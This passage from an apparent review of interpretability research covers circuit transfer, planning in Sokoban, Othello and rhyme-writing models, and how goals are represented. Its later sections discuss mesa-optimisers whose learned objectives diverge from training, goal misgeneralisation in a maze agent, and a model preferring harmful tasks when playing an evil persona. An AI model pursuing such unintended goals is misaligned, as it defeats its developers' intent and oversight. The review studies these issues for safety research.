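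Transfer tests can also miss differences like the one Franco and colleagues found, where the same layer-9 head belongs to the circuits for both name orders but receives different signals in each. Keeping a connection between two heads keeps whatever signal passes along it, so a circuit might transfer perfectly even if the signals differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation inside a part or at particular token positions.

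Bayat Makou and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Rai and colleagues, who found that circuits for copying a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons. The failures Rai and colleagues found were on other tasks and involved larger changes than one in word frequency. In a second experiment, on choosing between "is" and "are", Bayat Makou and colleagues found transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%, but they again varied only word frequency.

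One-way transfer also occurred in the copying task. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on the more common words reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so this explanation may not apply to their 86 one-way pairs. Still, the copying result shows that transfer can fail in one direction without a second mechanism.

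### When other parts take over

One property that helps explain why different circuits can do the same job is backup behaviour, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher switches off an important one. Suppose head P adds 2 to the score for "Mary" and head Q adds 0.2. Switching off P should lower the score by 2. But if Q then adds 1.5, the score falls by only 0.7, which makes P seem about a third as important as it was.

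According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that backup heads contributed more after important heads were ablated, and called this the Hydra effect. The researchers who mapped GPT-2's indirect-object circuit saw similar behaviour. A part that takes over after an ablation may contribute little when the network is intact, so it isn't necessarily part of the normal mechanism.

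The other property is redundancy, which exists before anyone intervenes. If routes X and Y can each carry the information on their own, removing X changes almost nothing, so ACDC leaves it out. Y is then indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested Y first, it would have kept X instead. Slight differences between prompts can also change which route it keeps, by pushing a connection just above or below the threshold for removal.

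Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one condition tended to rank near or below the selection boundary on a separate measure of importance, while core connections ranked well above it. This supports the explanation that small differences determine which connections are selected. They are more cautious about whether the intact model contains several independent routes. Their evidence is consistent with this, but proving it would require targeted tests that switch off several of the circuits.

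Different circuits alone therefore do not prove that the mechanisms differ, and GPT-2's layer-9 head shows that a shared set of parts does not prove they are the same. To check whether a difference is real, researchers can repeat the search on new prompts, keep the connections that recur, and test each circuit on the other circuits' inputs.

Researchers also need to test only the connections in the circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit. In the copying task, this looser test raised the apparent accuracy of the strict core by 22 to 85 percentage points, which could make an incomplete circuit look complete.

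### Does a stable circuit generalise better?

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that consistent circuits are a sign that a model will handle new cases well. Suppose a network has to decide whether the number of ones in a list is odd. It may succeed on longer lists than it saw in training if it learns one procedure for all lengths, but it will eventually run out of capacity if it learns a separate procedure for each length.

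Sun avoids choosing a cut-off for the circuit. Each connection gets a number instead:

importance = average loss without the connection − average loss with it

Sun calls the numbers for all the connections a soft circuit. Two soft circuits are similar if their numbers put the connections in much the same order, which Sun measures with a correlation. To measure stability, Sun divides a task into subtasks and averages the correlation over pairs of subtasks. A model counts as stable if this average is above a chosen value for each division considered.

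One test used Gemma-2-2B on addition problems in which each number had between one and eight digits, giving 64 subtasks. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for similarity, the soft circuits fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different group from those with the longer number second. Since a + b equals b + a, a model that had fully learned addition should treat both alike, but Gemma's accuracy on the two orders differed by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

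The number of groups depends on the limit. At a limit of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single group, and most of the separate groups appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun also plotted the soft circuits in a way that doesn't depend on the limit and found similar clusters.

The link with accuracy is a correlation, and Sun says only that it may be causal. The importance scores may also be less reliable on problems that the model often gets wrong, so low accuracy could make circuits look unstable rather than result from their instability.

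Sun's second test shows that stability isn't always desirable. Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated expressions built from "True", "False" and logical operators. Adding brackets to an expression whose only operator is "not" never changes the answer, but it reduced the model's accuracy by 40%. The model also used significantly different soft circuits with and without brackets.

When an expression also contains "and" or "or", brackets can change the answer, so different circuits are appropriate. Phi-1.5 also used different circuits for these expressions, and its accuracy changed much less. Since the circuits differed whether or not the model failed, a difference indicates a problem only if the researcher already knows that the two kinds of expression call for the same procedure.

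In a third test, two larger models judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step improved their accuracy and made their soft circuits more similar across random fifths of the dataset. Sun suggests that written reasoning breaks a problem into simpler steps that the model can handle by reusing the same parts. Accuracy and similarity could also have risen for separate reasons, and two models are too few to tell.

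Sun acknowledges that different soft circuits can carry out the same algorithm, but still counts them as different, arguing that duplicate mechanisms make a model more complex and should weaken generalisation. This argument requires the duplicates to exist in the model, but in the copying task, circuits varied almost as much between repeated searches as between conditions. For the addition problems, repeating each measurement with fresh examples would show how much of the difference between subtasks is sampling variation. Testing whether a circuit found with the longer number first also works with the longer number second would then help show whether Gemma has two addition procedures or one that it applies unevenly.

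## Do planners and world models stay the same from input to input?

A planner or a world model has to work in thousands of different situations, while a circuit for choosing a name or adding two numbers does one short job. It therefore matters more what stays the same across inputs. The network might use the same weights every time. It might use different weights but keep the result in a constant format, so that one read-out function works on every input. Or only the behaviour might stay the same, if the network keeps choosing good moves but nothing inside it matches up from one input to the next.

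### Reading a plan off the board

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. This is why researchers often use the game to test planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a Sokoban agent called DRC, which learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the rules or search procedure. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of its three layers. The layers run three times before each move. They use convolution, which computes a square's new numbers from that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board.

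The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". A probe has 32 weights for each answer, or 160 in all. For each answer, it multiplies the square's 32 numbers by the matching weights and adds the results, then picks the answer with the highest total.

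Each probe has to work on every square of every level. In 1,000 games on held-out levels, these probes did far better than probes given only the board. Also giving them the activations from the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each square's prediction at that square.

Together, the predictions look like a plan, with arrows leading from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. The arrows change as the network computes. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. In some levels, an early plan ran into an obstacle and a later one went around it.

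To test whether the agent acts on these predictions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They made 25 levels of each type by hand, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200. A probe's weights for an answer are also a direction in the hidden state, so adding the "never" weights to the hidden state at squares on the short route marks that route as unused. They also added the weights for the direction that starts the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

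| Layer | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes came from ordinary levels but still had the intended effect in levels built for this experiment. The plan's format is therefore stable, and the agent uses it. One reason for caution is that random vectors about as long as the real ones also succeeded roughly 30% of the time in most conditions, though this varied widely between vectors.

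Bush and colleagues also found plans in levels unlike those in training, including levels with extra boxes, levels where walls appeared or vanished during play, and levels without the agent. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often planning works in such levels.

### Weights that extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC agent, trained on 10×10 boards, and could read its plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, and the values of one of these numbers across the whole board form a grid called a channel. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold paths. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

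The researchers tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step, so the channels couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

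The plan is different in every level, but the weights that build it are the same. Suppose a box is on the first of five squares in a row and its target is on the fifth. In simplified form, the network does the following:

1. It activates the "box right" channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, from which a push to the right would reach the target.
2. One group of weights copies the activation one square to the right, from 1 to 2. Another group copies it one square to the left, from 4 to 3.
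3. Squares 1 to 4 are now active, so the plan is to push the box to the right four times.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these groups of weights plan extension kernels. Other kernels pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, which lets the path turn. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to turn only where they can't continue straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry a negative value back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. If two routes remain, channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split, until only the stronger route is left. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

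A kernel that shifts activation one square to the right also describes what a push to the right does to a box. The researchers therefore regard the kernels as part of a transition model, the part of a world model that predicts the effects of actions. The transition model is stored in the weights, so it is the same for every level.

The plan can move between channels. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push while a short-term channel holds the earlier one. Once the first box has crossed, the later push moves into its own short-term channel. A researcher who watched only the short-term channels would miss the later push until the first box had crossed.

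Some channels also matter only in certain situations. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed channel values to make the agent choose a different move, they succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels but only 53.2% with the channels for the agent's own path. They say the second figure is lower because the agent's path affects its next move only when it isn't pushing a box. Probes from earlier work scored lower on both, at 82.5% and 20.7%. The researchers say those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

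### How far does the Sokoban planner carry over?

Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the kernels to get the agent to solve a 40×40 level, 16 times the area of its training boards. They first had to multiply the extension kernels by 1.4 because longer paths were otherwise unstable. This was only one level, but it suggests that the path-building method also works on larger boards, even if the original weights are too weak for it.

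The main analysis covers a single network, but the same kinds of channels and kernels appear in four others trained independently, so training seems to produce this solution regularly. The description is still incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no identified pattern, and the clean kernels shown are averages over many messier ones.

Convolution also guarantees part of the stability. It applies the same weights to every square, so a rule for extending a path near the top left corner also works near the bottom right, and the network had to learn the rule only once.

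The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has some of the same advantage, because its transformer treats each square of the board like a token and so uses the same MLPs to process every square. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network represents future optimal moves and that these representations are crucial to its output in certain positions. The restriction to certain positions matters because a network can have a look-ahead mechanism that it relies on for some inputs and not for others.

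### One board, many local rules

The results differ for Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, without giving it the board state.

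The board can nevertheless be decoded from its hidden state. Linear probes at first failed to distinguish black discs from white ones, but they worked almost perfectly when researchers used them to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. A black disc that stays on its square therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" on every move. The codes for "mine" and "yours" are constant, but someone looking for a fixed code for "black" would conclude that the representation keeps changing.

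The model also uses this representation. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the hidden state along the directions the probes had learned. The model then almost always output only moves that were legal on the edited board. Like the Sokoban agents, Othello-GPT uses one format across positions, and that format affects what the network does.

The way the model computes the board looks less uniform. Researchers who studied the internals of an eight-layer version in 2024 found evidence of many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc on A1, the opponent holds B1, and the player holds C1, then B1 changes hands. Othello would need many such rules, because there are 960 ways to pair a square where a player can place a disc with a square at the far end of a line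 that the disc could flip, and each pair may need several rules for what lies between.

The researchers' best guess was that the model relies on such a collection of rules, but they couldn't exclude a single compact algorithm working alongside it. They also found that the model's record of the board often strengthens and weakens again from layer to layer, as one might expect if many rules contribute separately and some correct others.

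A collection of local rules can result from a model's design rather than from poor learning. Othello-GPT's tokens are moves, not squares, so the transformer shares its weights between moves but not between parts of the board. A rule learned for the top edge therefore doesn't automatically apply to the bottom edge. The model also has only eight layers to update the whole board, which favours many small rules that can run in parallel.

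So whether Othello-GPT has one world model depends on the criterion. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires a simple function that reads the state from the activations, and a single set of probes does that for the whole game. If the criterion is a single mechanism that updates the board, the best guess is that the model doesn't meet it, because it has a large collection of fragments and uses different ones in different positions.

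### Do the pieces fit together?

A collection of local rules can predict legal moves well without describing one consistent world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proposes a formal way to check whether a model has recovered such a world. It treats the world as a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states, the moves allowed in each state, and the state each move leads to. A model has recovered this world if the sequences of moves it can produce are exactly those the automaton allows.

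The usual test measures how often the model's next move is legal. A model can score almost perfectly on this test while representing little of the state, even though a model whose next-move predictions are exactly right in every situation has recovered the automaton.

A lift in a 100-floor building can only move "up" or "down", and both moves are legal on every floor except the top and bottom. A lift that moves at random spends about 1% of its steps on those two floors. A model that picks "up" or "down" with equal probability would therefore pick an impossible move only about 0.5% of the time, even though it has no information about which floor the lift is on.

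The better test checks sequences of several moves. Two states are different if some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. Floors 50 and 51 allow the same next ten moves. They differ only after 50 moves in the same direction, which would take the lift out of the building from one floor but not from the other. The shortest sequences that separate two states form the Myhill-Nerode boundary. In one of the paper's examples, these sequences range from four to 30 moves, so checking single moves could never show whether a model distinguishes the two states.

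The same reasoning gives a test of whether a world model stays the same across inputs. Two different histories can lead to the same state, as when the lift reaches floor 7 from above or from below. A model with a consistent representation should accept the same continuations after both. In Othello, different move orders can often lead to the same position. If the model relies on local rules that make slightly different errors for each order, it could end up with different internal boards for the same position, and a probe that is right about most squares could easily hide this.

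### Planning a rhyme

Language models have no board, so it is harder to say what a plan would look like. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Its second line ended in "like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used an attribution graph to trace how the model arrived at "rabbit". They first trained a 30-million-feature replacement for the model's MLPs, in which most features are inactive on any given token. Then, for one prompt, they calculated how the active features affected each other and the output, and removed the unimportant features.

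The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" were active. These activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which prepares for the comparison at the end of the line.

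This meets both conditions in Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. It is also closer than their "accountant" example to a planner that evaluates alternatives, since two candidates are active before the model writes the line. But the graph doesn't show a separate part that compares them. One candidate may simply receive more support from the first line.

Some of the evidence extends beyond this poem. The researchers took the feature for "rabbit" and a feature for "green" from another poem, and activated each at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". The rest of the network can therefore use a planned word that the poem didn't suggest.

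The "green" feature responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings, so it isn't a dedicated planning component. It counts as a plan here because it is active at the line break. In the "rabbit" couplet, changing the planned word affected the ending only when the researchers made the change at the line-break token.

### What a graph of one prompt leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the 30 million features may not have included one for the planned word. The graphs alone don't show which explanation is right, so "half the poems" isn't an estimate of how often the model plans or a lower limit on its ability to plan.

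An attribution graph is also specific to its prompt. It takes the prompt's attention pattern as given and includes a correction for everything the replacement features failed to reproduce, and both of these change from prompt to prompt. The researchers describe their cases as proofs that a mechanism exists in a certain context, and say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

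Comparing graphs can make a network look more changeable than it is. In another experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in three languages. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten of those appeared in all three graphs. Pruning removed the other ten from at least one graph because they had too little influence there. Two features with different labels can also contribute to the same mechanism, so the overlap between graphs is only a lower limit on what the prompts share.

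Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with their own work, which explains the weights and so applies to all inputs. But their network is far smaller than Claude, and convolution keeps its plan arranged by square. An equivalent explanation for the poems would identify the weights that turn a rhyme sound into candidate words and show that they do so for any first line. The injection experiment tests only the later step, in which the model writes towards a word already chosen.

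### A common format for words not yet written

A follow-up from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from directions that don't depend on a single prompt. The researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state affects what a model writes at that point or later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. For each layer and vocabulary item, their method, called the Jacobian lens, gives one vector that tends to make the model write that item, now or later.

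The lens also finds planned rhymes. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line. Without intervention, the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", while leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged, made the line end in "morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme. This is again a single poem, but the vectors came from an average over other texts, not from a graph of this poem.

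A larger test reused vectors across tasks, with 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and number words. For example, prompts asked for a country's capital, language or continent, and the researchers swapped the vectors for "France" and "China". If every task reads the country in the same format, the same swap should change the answer in all of them. The researchers tried 12 swaps per task.

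The exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original word's vector was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses.

The researchers compare these vectors to a global workspace, the neuroscience term for a shared store that many brain processes can read from and write to. Only about 25 of the vectors are clearly active at a time, mostly in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state. But later MLPs amplify them about ten times as strongly as random directions, and certain attention heads pass them on to other tokens. The workspace's content changes quickly. When a list of animals turned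 into a list of colours, the animals largely disappeared from it after a single colour.

For a planner, this would mean that the format stays constant while the contents change. A planned "fight" and a planned "light" are different vectors, but later parts of the network can use both in the same way. That is a reason to describe the network as having one way of using plans, not a separate planner for each word. It is weaker evidence about how the network chooses the word, since many different parts could write to the same workspace. The researchers don't claim that the processing outside the workspace consists of clearly separate modules.

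### The same information by two routes

Some information reaches the output without passing through the workspace. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose lines all had about the same width. When it continued the text, it broke the line at roughly the right point, and no numbers appeared in the workspace. The researchers changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties, but the line still broke in the same place. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65.

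The model evidently has the line length in both cases, but which representation it uses depends on the task. Similarly, with a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue the passage, "Spanish" was also present in the workspace, but replacing it didn't stop the model from writing in Spanish.

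A world model could therefore look present in one test and absent in another on the same text. If researchers change the relevant vector and see no effect, they have shown that the task they tested doesn't depend on it, but another task might. Conversely, editing the workspace could change everything a model says about a situation while leaving some of its routine behaviour unchanged.

Removing the ten most active vectors at each token had similarly uneven effects. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on questions that require an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero under the strongest version of the removal, and its sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Writing a sonnet requires more than planning rhymes, so the drop doesn't show that planning alone was damaged.

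In a mixture-of-experts model, all the experts in a layer read from and write to the same hidden state, so a planned word could keep the same direction in that state while the experts that act on it change from one poem to the next. To test this, researchers could inject the same word into many poems and record which experts the router selects on the tokens leading up to the rhyme. They could then switch those experts off in new poems to see whether the model needs the same ones each time.

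## Is a goal stored in one place or put together by context?

Suppose a researcher changes one thing inside a game-playing network, and the agent starts heading for a different object. If the agent does this on every level and from every starting point, the network probably reads its goal from one place. If the agent does it only near the object or only in certain rooms, the network more likely has several tendencies, each triggered by different situations.

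This test can mislead in both directions. An edit can fail because it was too weak or missed other copies of the same information. It can also succeed everywhere because it changed what the agent perceives without changing its goal, just as moving the cross on a treasure map changes where people dig but not what they are looking for.

### An optimiser or a bundle of tendencies?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes systems that have been optimised from systems that optimise. Training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture. Training might also produce a network that runs its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the learning algorithm that produces it the base optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem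 of giving the mesa-optimiser the right objective.

According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this might happen because a model that has to handle very varied inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorising one for each input. The objective it uses in that search only has to agree with the training objective on the training data, so the two can differ on other inputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring, although people act out of pleasure, love and curiosity.

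Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a different account, shard theory, in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Those thoughts then become more likely in similar situations. Several shards can be active at once, each favouring plans that lead to its own goal.

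Shard theory is a theory about people. It competes with the view that brains make decisions using explicit representations of value, which Aronowitz (2024) calls the straightforward answer in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. As *shard theory is it true for humans* points out, the theory might also apply to many AI systems, because they too are trained with reinforcement learning. An episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP featuring Pope contrasted coherent optimisation with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires" (AXRP, 2023).

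In the simplest version of a learned optimiser, a search process reads its objective from one component. Replacing the objective should redirect the agent in every situation without making it worse at planning. If the network has shards instead, switching one off should remove the agent's attraction to one object without changing its attraction to others.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a goal is stored in one place or put together by context, because a single objective can have several terms. Suppose an agent values cheese at 10 and a corner of the maze at 6, and subtracts 1 for every step. If the corner is two steps away, the agent will go to the cheese when it is three steps away (7 against 4) but to the corner when the cheese is nine steps away (1 against 4). The same fixed objective leads the agent to different places in different contexts.

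### A mouse with two destinations

Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a navigation task could give an agent the wrong goal if the reward was always in the same area, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Langosco and colleagues later trained networks on such a task. A mouse starts in the bottom left of a maze and is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always within the top-right 5×5 squares during training. The network has 3.5 million parameters and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

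In new mazes, the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse still navigated well, but it sometimes ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied this network in a project that Turner supervised. They ran it on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training area and the paths to cheese and corner separated at some point, the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

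- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when these three distances were longer. The first two would also matter to an agent with a single objective and a penalty per step. The third, a straight-line distance, shouldn't matter to such an agent, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues therefore argue that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, as shard theory would predict.

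The evidence that the third distance matters is weak. Leaving it out reduced accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the researchers are less confident in its influence than in the step count's. They also analysed 13 networks, each trained with a different-sized cheese area. In four of them, the third distance had no effect or a slight effect in the opposite direction.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

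About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that covers the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. They then ran the network on a second maze and copied these channels' values from that run into a run on the first maze.

At the decision squares of 200 mazes, copying the channels' values from a second maze changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place there, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information. The effect was much smaller when averaged over all squares of a maze. Copying from a random maze changed move probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for a maze with the cheese in the same place. The researchers acknowledge that this effect is weaker than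 they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. One possible reason is that most squares offer only one sensible way forward.

They could also move the mouse's target by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations in this layer, in channel 55, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they multiplied the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to the target and took the nth root, where n is the number of moves. If the three moves on a path have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the result is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6.

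In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average probability of 0.647 per correct move across all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are not success rates. A mouse that made each correct move with a probability of 0.695 would walk ten squares straight to the target less than 3% of the time, though it might still get there by a detour.

Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. When the researchers copied in channel values from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find. Some failures are therefore due to incomplete edits. Others may reflect the mouse's normal behaviour, since it also tends to ignore distant real cheese.

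All these edits change where the network represents the cheese, but not what makes the mouse go after it. Mini and colleagues came closer to changing the latter with two vectors. The cheese vector is the activations for a maze with cheese minus the activations for the same maze without it. The top-right vector is the activations for a maze with a path added further into the top-right corner minus the activations for the original maze.

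| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | More corner-seeking | No reduction in corner-seeking |

Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so the vector doesn't represent a general attraction to cheese. The top-right vector, however, often transferred to other mazes.

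When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, they got both effects. Shard theory predicts this, but a single objective with one term for cheese and another for the corner would produce the same result. The experiments rule out a single stored destination for every maze, but not a learned optimiser, because the researchers did not look for a search process.

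### Changing one word of an instruction

A goal is easier to locate when a robot receives it in words. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one simulated scene, the instruction was to pick up the black bowl on the stove, and a second black bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. They left the instruction unchanged but, in the model's hidden state at the word "stove", replaced features of that word with features of "wooden cabinet".

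Swapping 16 features per word after the model's first layer made the robot pick up the other bowl in all 20 runs, while swapping random features never did. The reverse swap, from cabinet to stove, worked in only eight of 20 runs with 16 features per word, but in all 20 with up to 64. Copying in the other word's entire hidden state worked in ten of ten runs in both scenes. The model can evidently get its goal from this one word in both scenes, so the differences between them seem to come mainly from the choice of features.

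Copying the hidden state of the goal word worked only in the early layers, up to layer 6 (of layers 0–17) when the goal was a location and up to layer 2 when it was a type of object, such as ketchup or barbecue sauce. The edit worked up to layer 13 when the researchers also replaced the rest of the instruction and the tokens that represent the camera images. By the middle layers, information about the goal has apparently spread from the word to the image tokens, so where the goal is stored depends on the layer.

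The researchers excluded scenes in which the robot succeeded without an instruction more than three times in ten, so that the instruction mattered in the scenes they kept. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 61 of 100 runs with no instruction, so the scene itself often triggered the usual behaviour. The same robot can therefore follow a goal word in some scenes but fall back on its usual behaviour in others.

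### One scale, different preferences

An edit that works in every context may act on how a model compares options rather than on what makes it prefer one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks. They calculated a preference score for each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the hidden state. They used the probe's weights as a direction, adding it at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at those of the other. Depending on the edit's sign and strength, the model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time. A random direction had no effect.

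They found this direction using the model's default assistant persona, but it also worked when they prompted the model to play six other characters. On average, it moved the choice between about 5% and 95%. But which tasks scored highest depended on the character. The probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the default assistant, and the order reversed when the model played an evil character.

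The model thus seems to have a common scale for how much the current character favours a task, while the context determines where each task falls on it. This doesn't fit an optimiser with one fixed objective for every character. It fits shard theory better, since shards that compete for influence would need some common measure, but the theory doesn't require that measure to be a single direction.

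The scale may not be universal. Steering produced no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that its architecture may respond differently to edits in a single layer. In the same model, a probe trained on the default assistant was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a character created by fine-tuning, and vice versa. The researchers also found other, unrelated directions that predicted preferences, so they don't claim that this one is unique.

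Edits can also work for some conflicts and not others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes attempts to change which of two contradictory instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. One shared direction raised the measure of successful switches from 0.132 to 0.530, but two switches, one involving JSON output and the other verb tense, stayed near zero. The direction that best separated the cases only reached 0.156, so an accurate probe doesn't necessarily identify what causes the choice.

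Language models also seem to use both shared and separate parts to express values. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) found that fewer than 0.4% of neurons were related to values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared values that a model expresses by default with values that a prompt asks for. Some neurons served both, and amplifying these often had a larger effect than amplifying neurons that served only one.

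### Is there a search behind the goal?

The Sokoban agents come closest to a learned optimiser, because they form and revise plans before they move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) connects this work with mesa-optimisation. But when Bush and colleagues edited the plan, the agent changed its route and still aimed to get every box onto a target. The experiment located the plan, but not an objective that a researcher could replace.

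Arghal and colleagues found signs that gpt-oss-20b had a stable goal but that context also influenced its moves. They had the model move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change its performance, as one would expect if the agent pursues the square wherever it is. They then added a key to grids that had no door. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

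This resembles a shard that formed because keys are useful in many games. But the system prompt explained what the key symbol meant, so the agent may simply have inferred that the key mattered for the task.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable place in a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers failed, and the researchers concluded that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. But this only shows that these classifiers found no common code in the weights of separately trained networks. A single network could still represent its goal consistently in its activations, which is where researchers looked in the maze and robot studies.

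### A tendency that depends on which experts run

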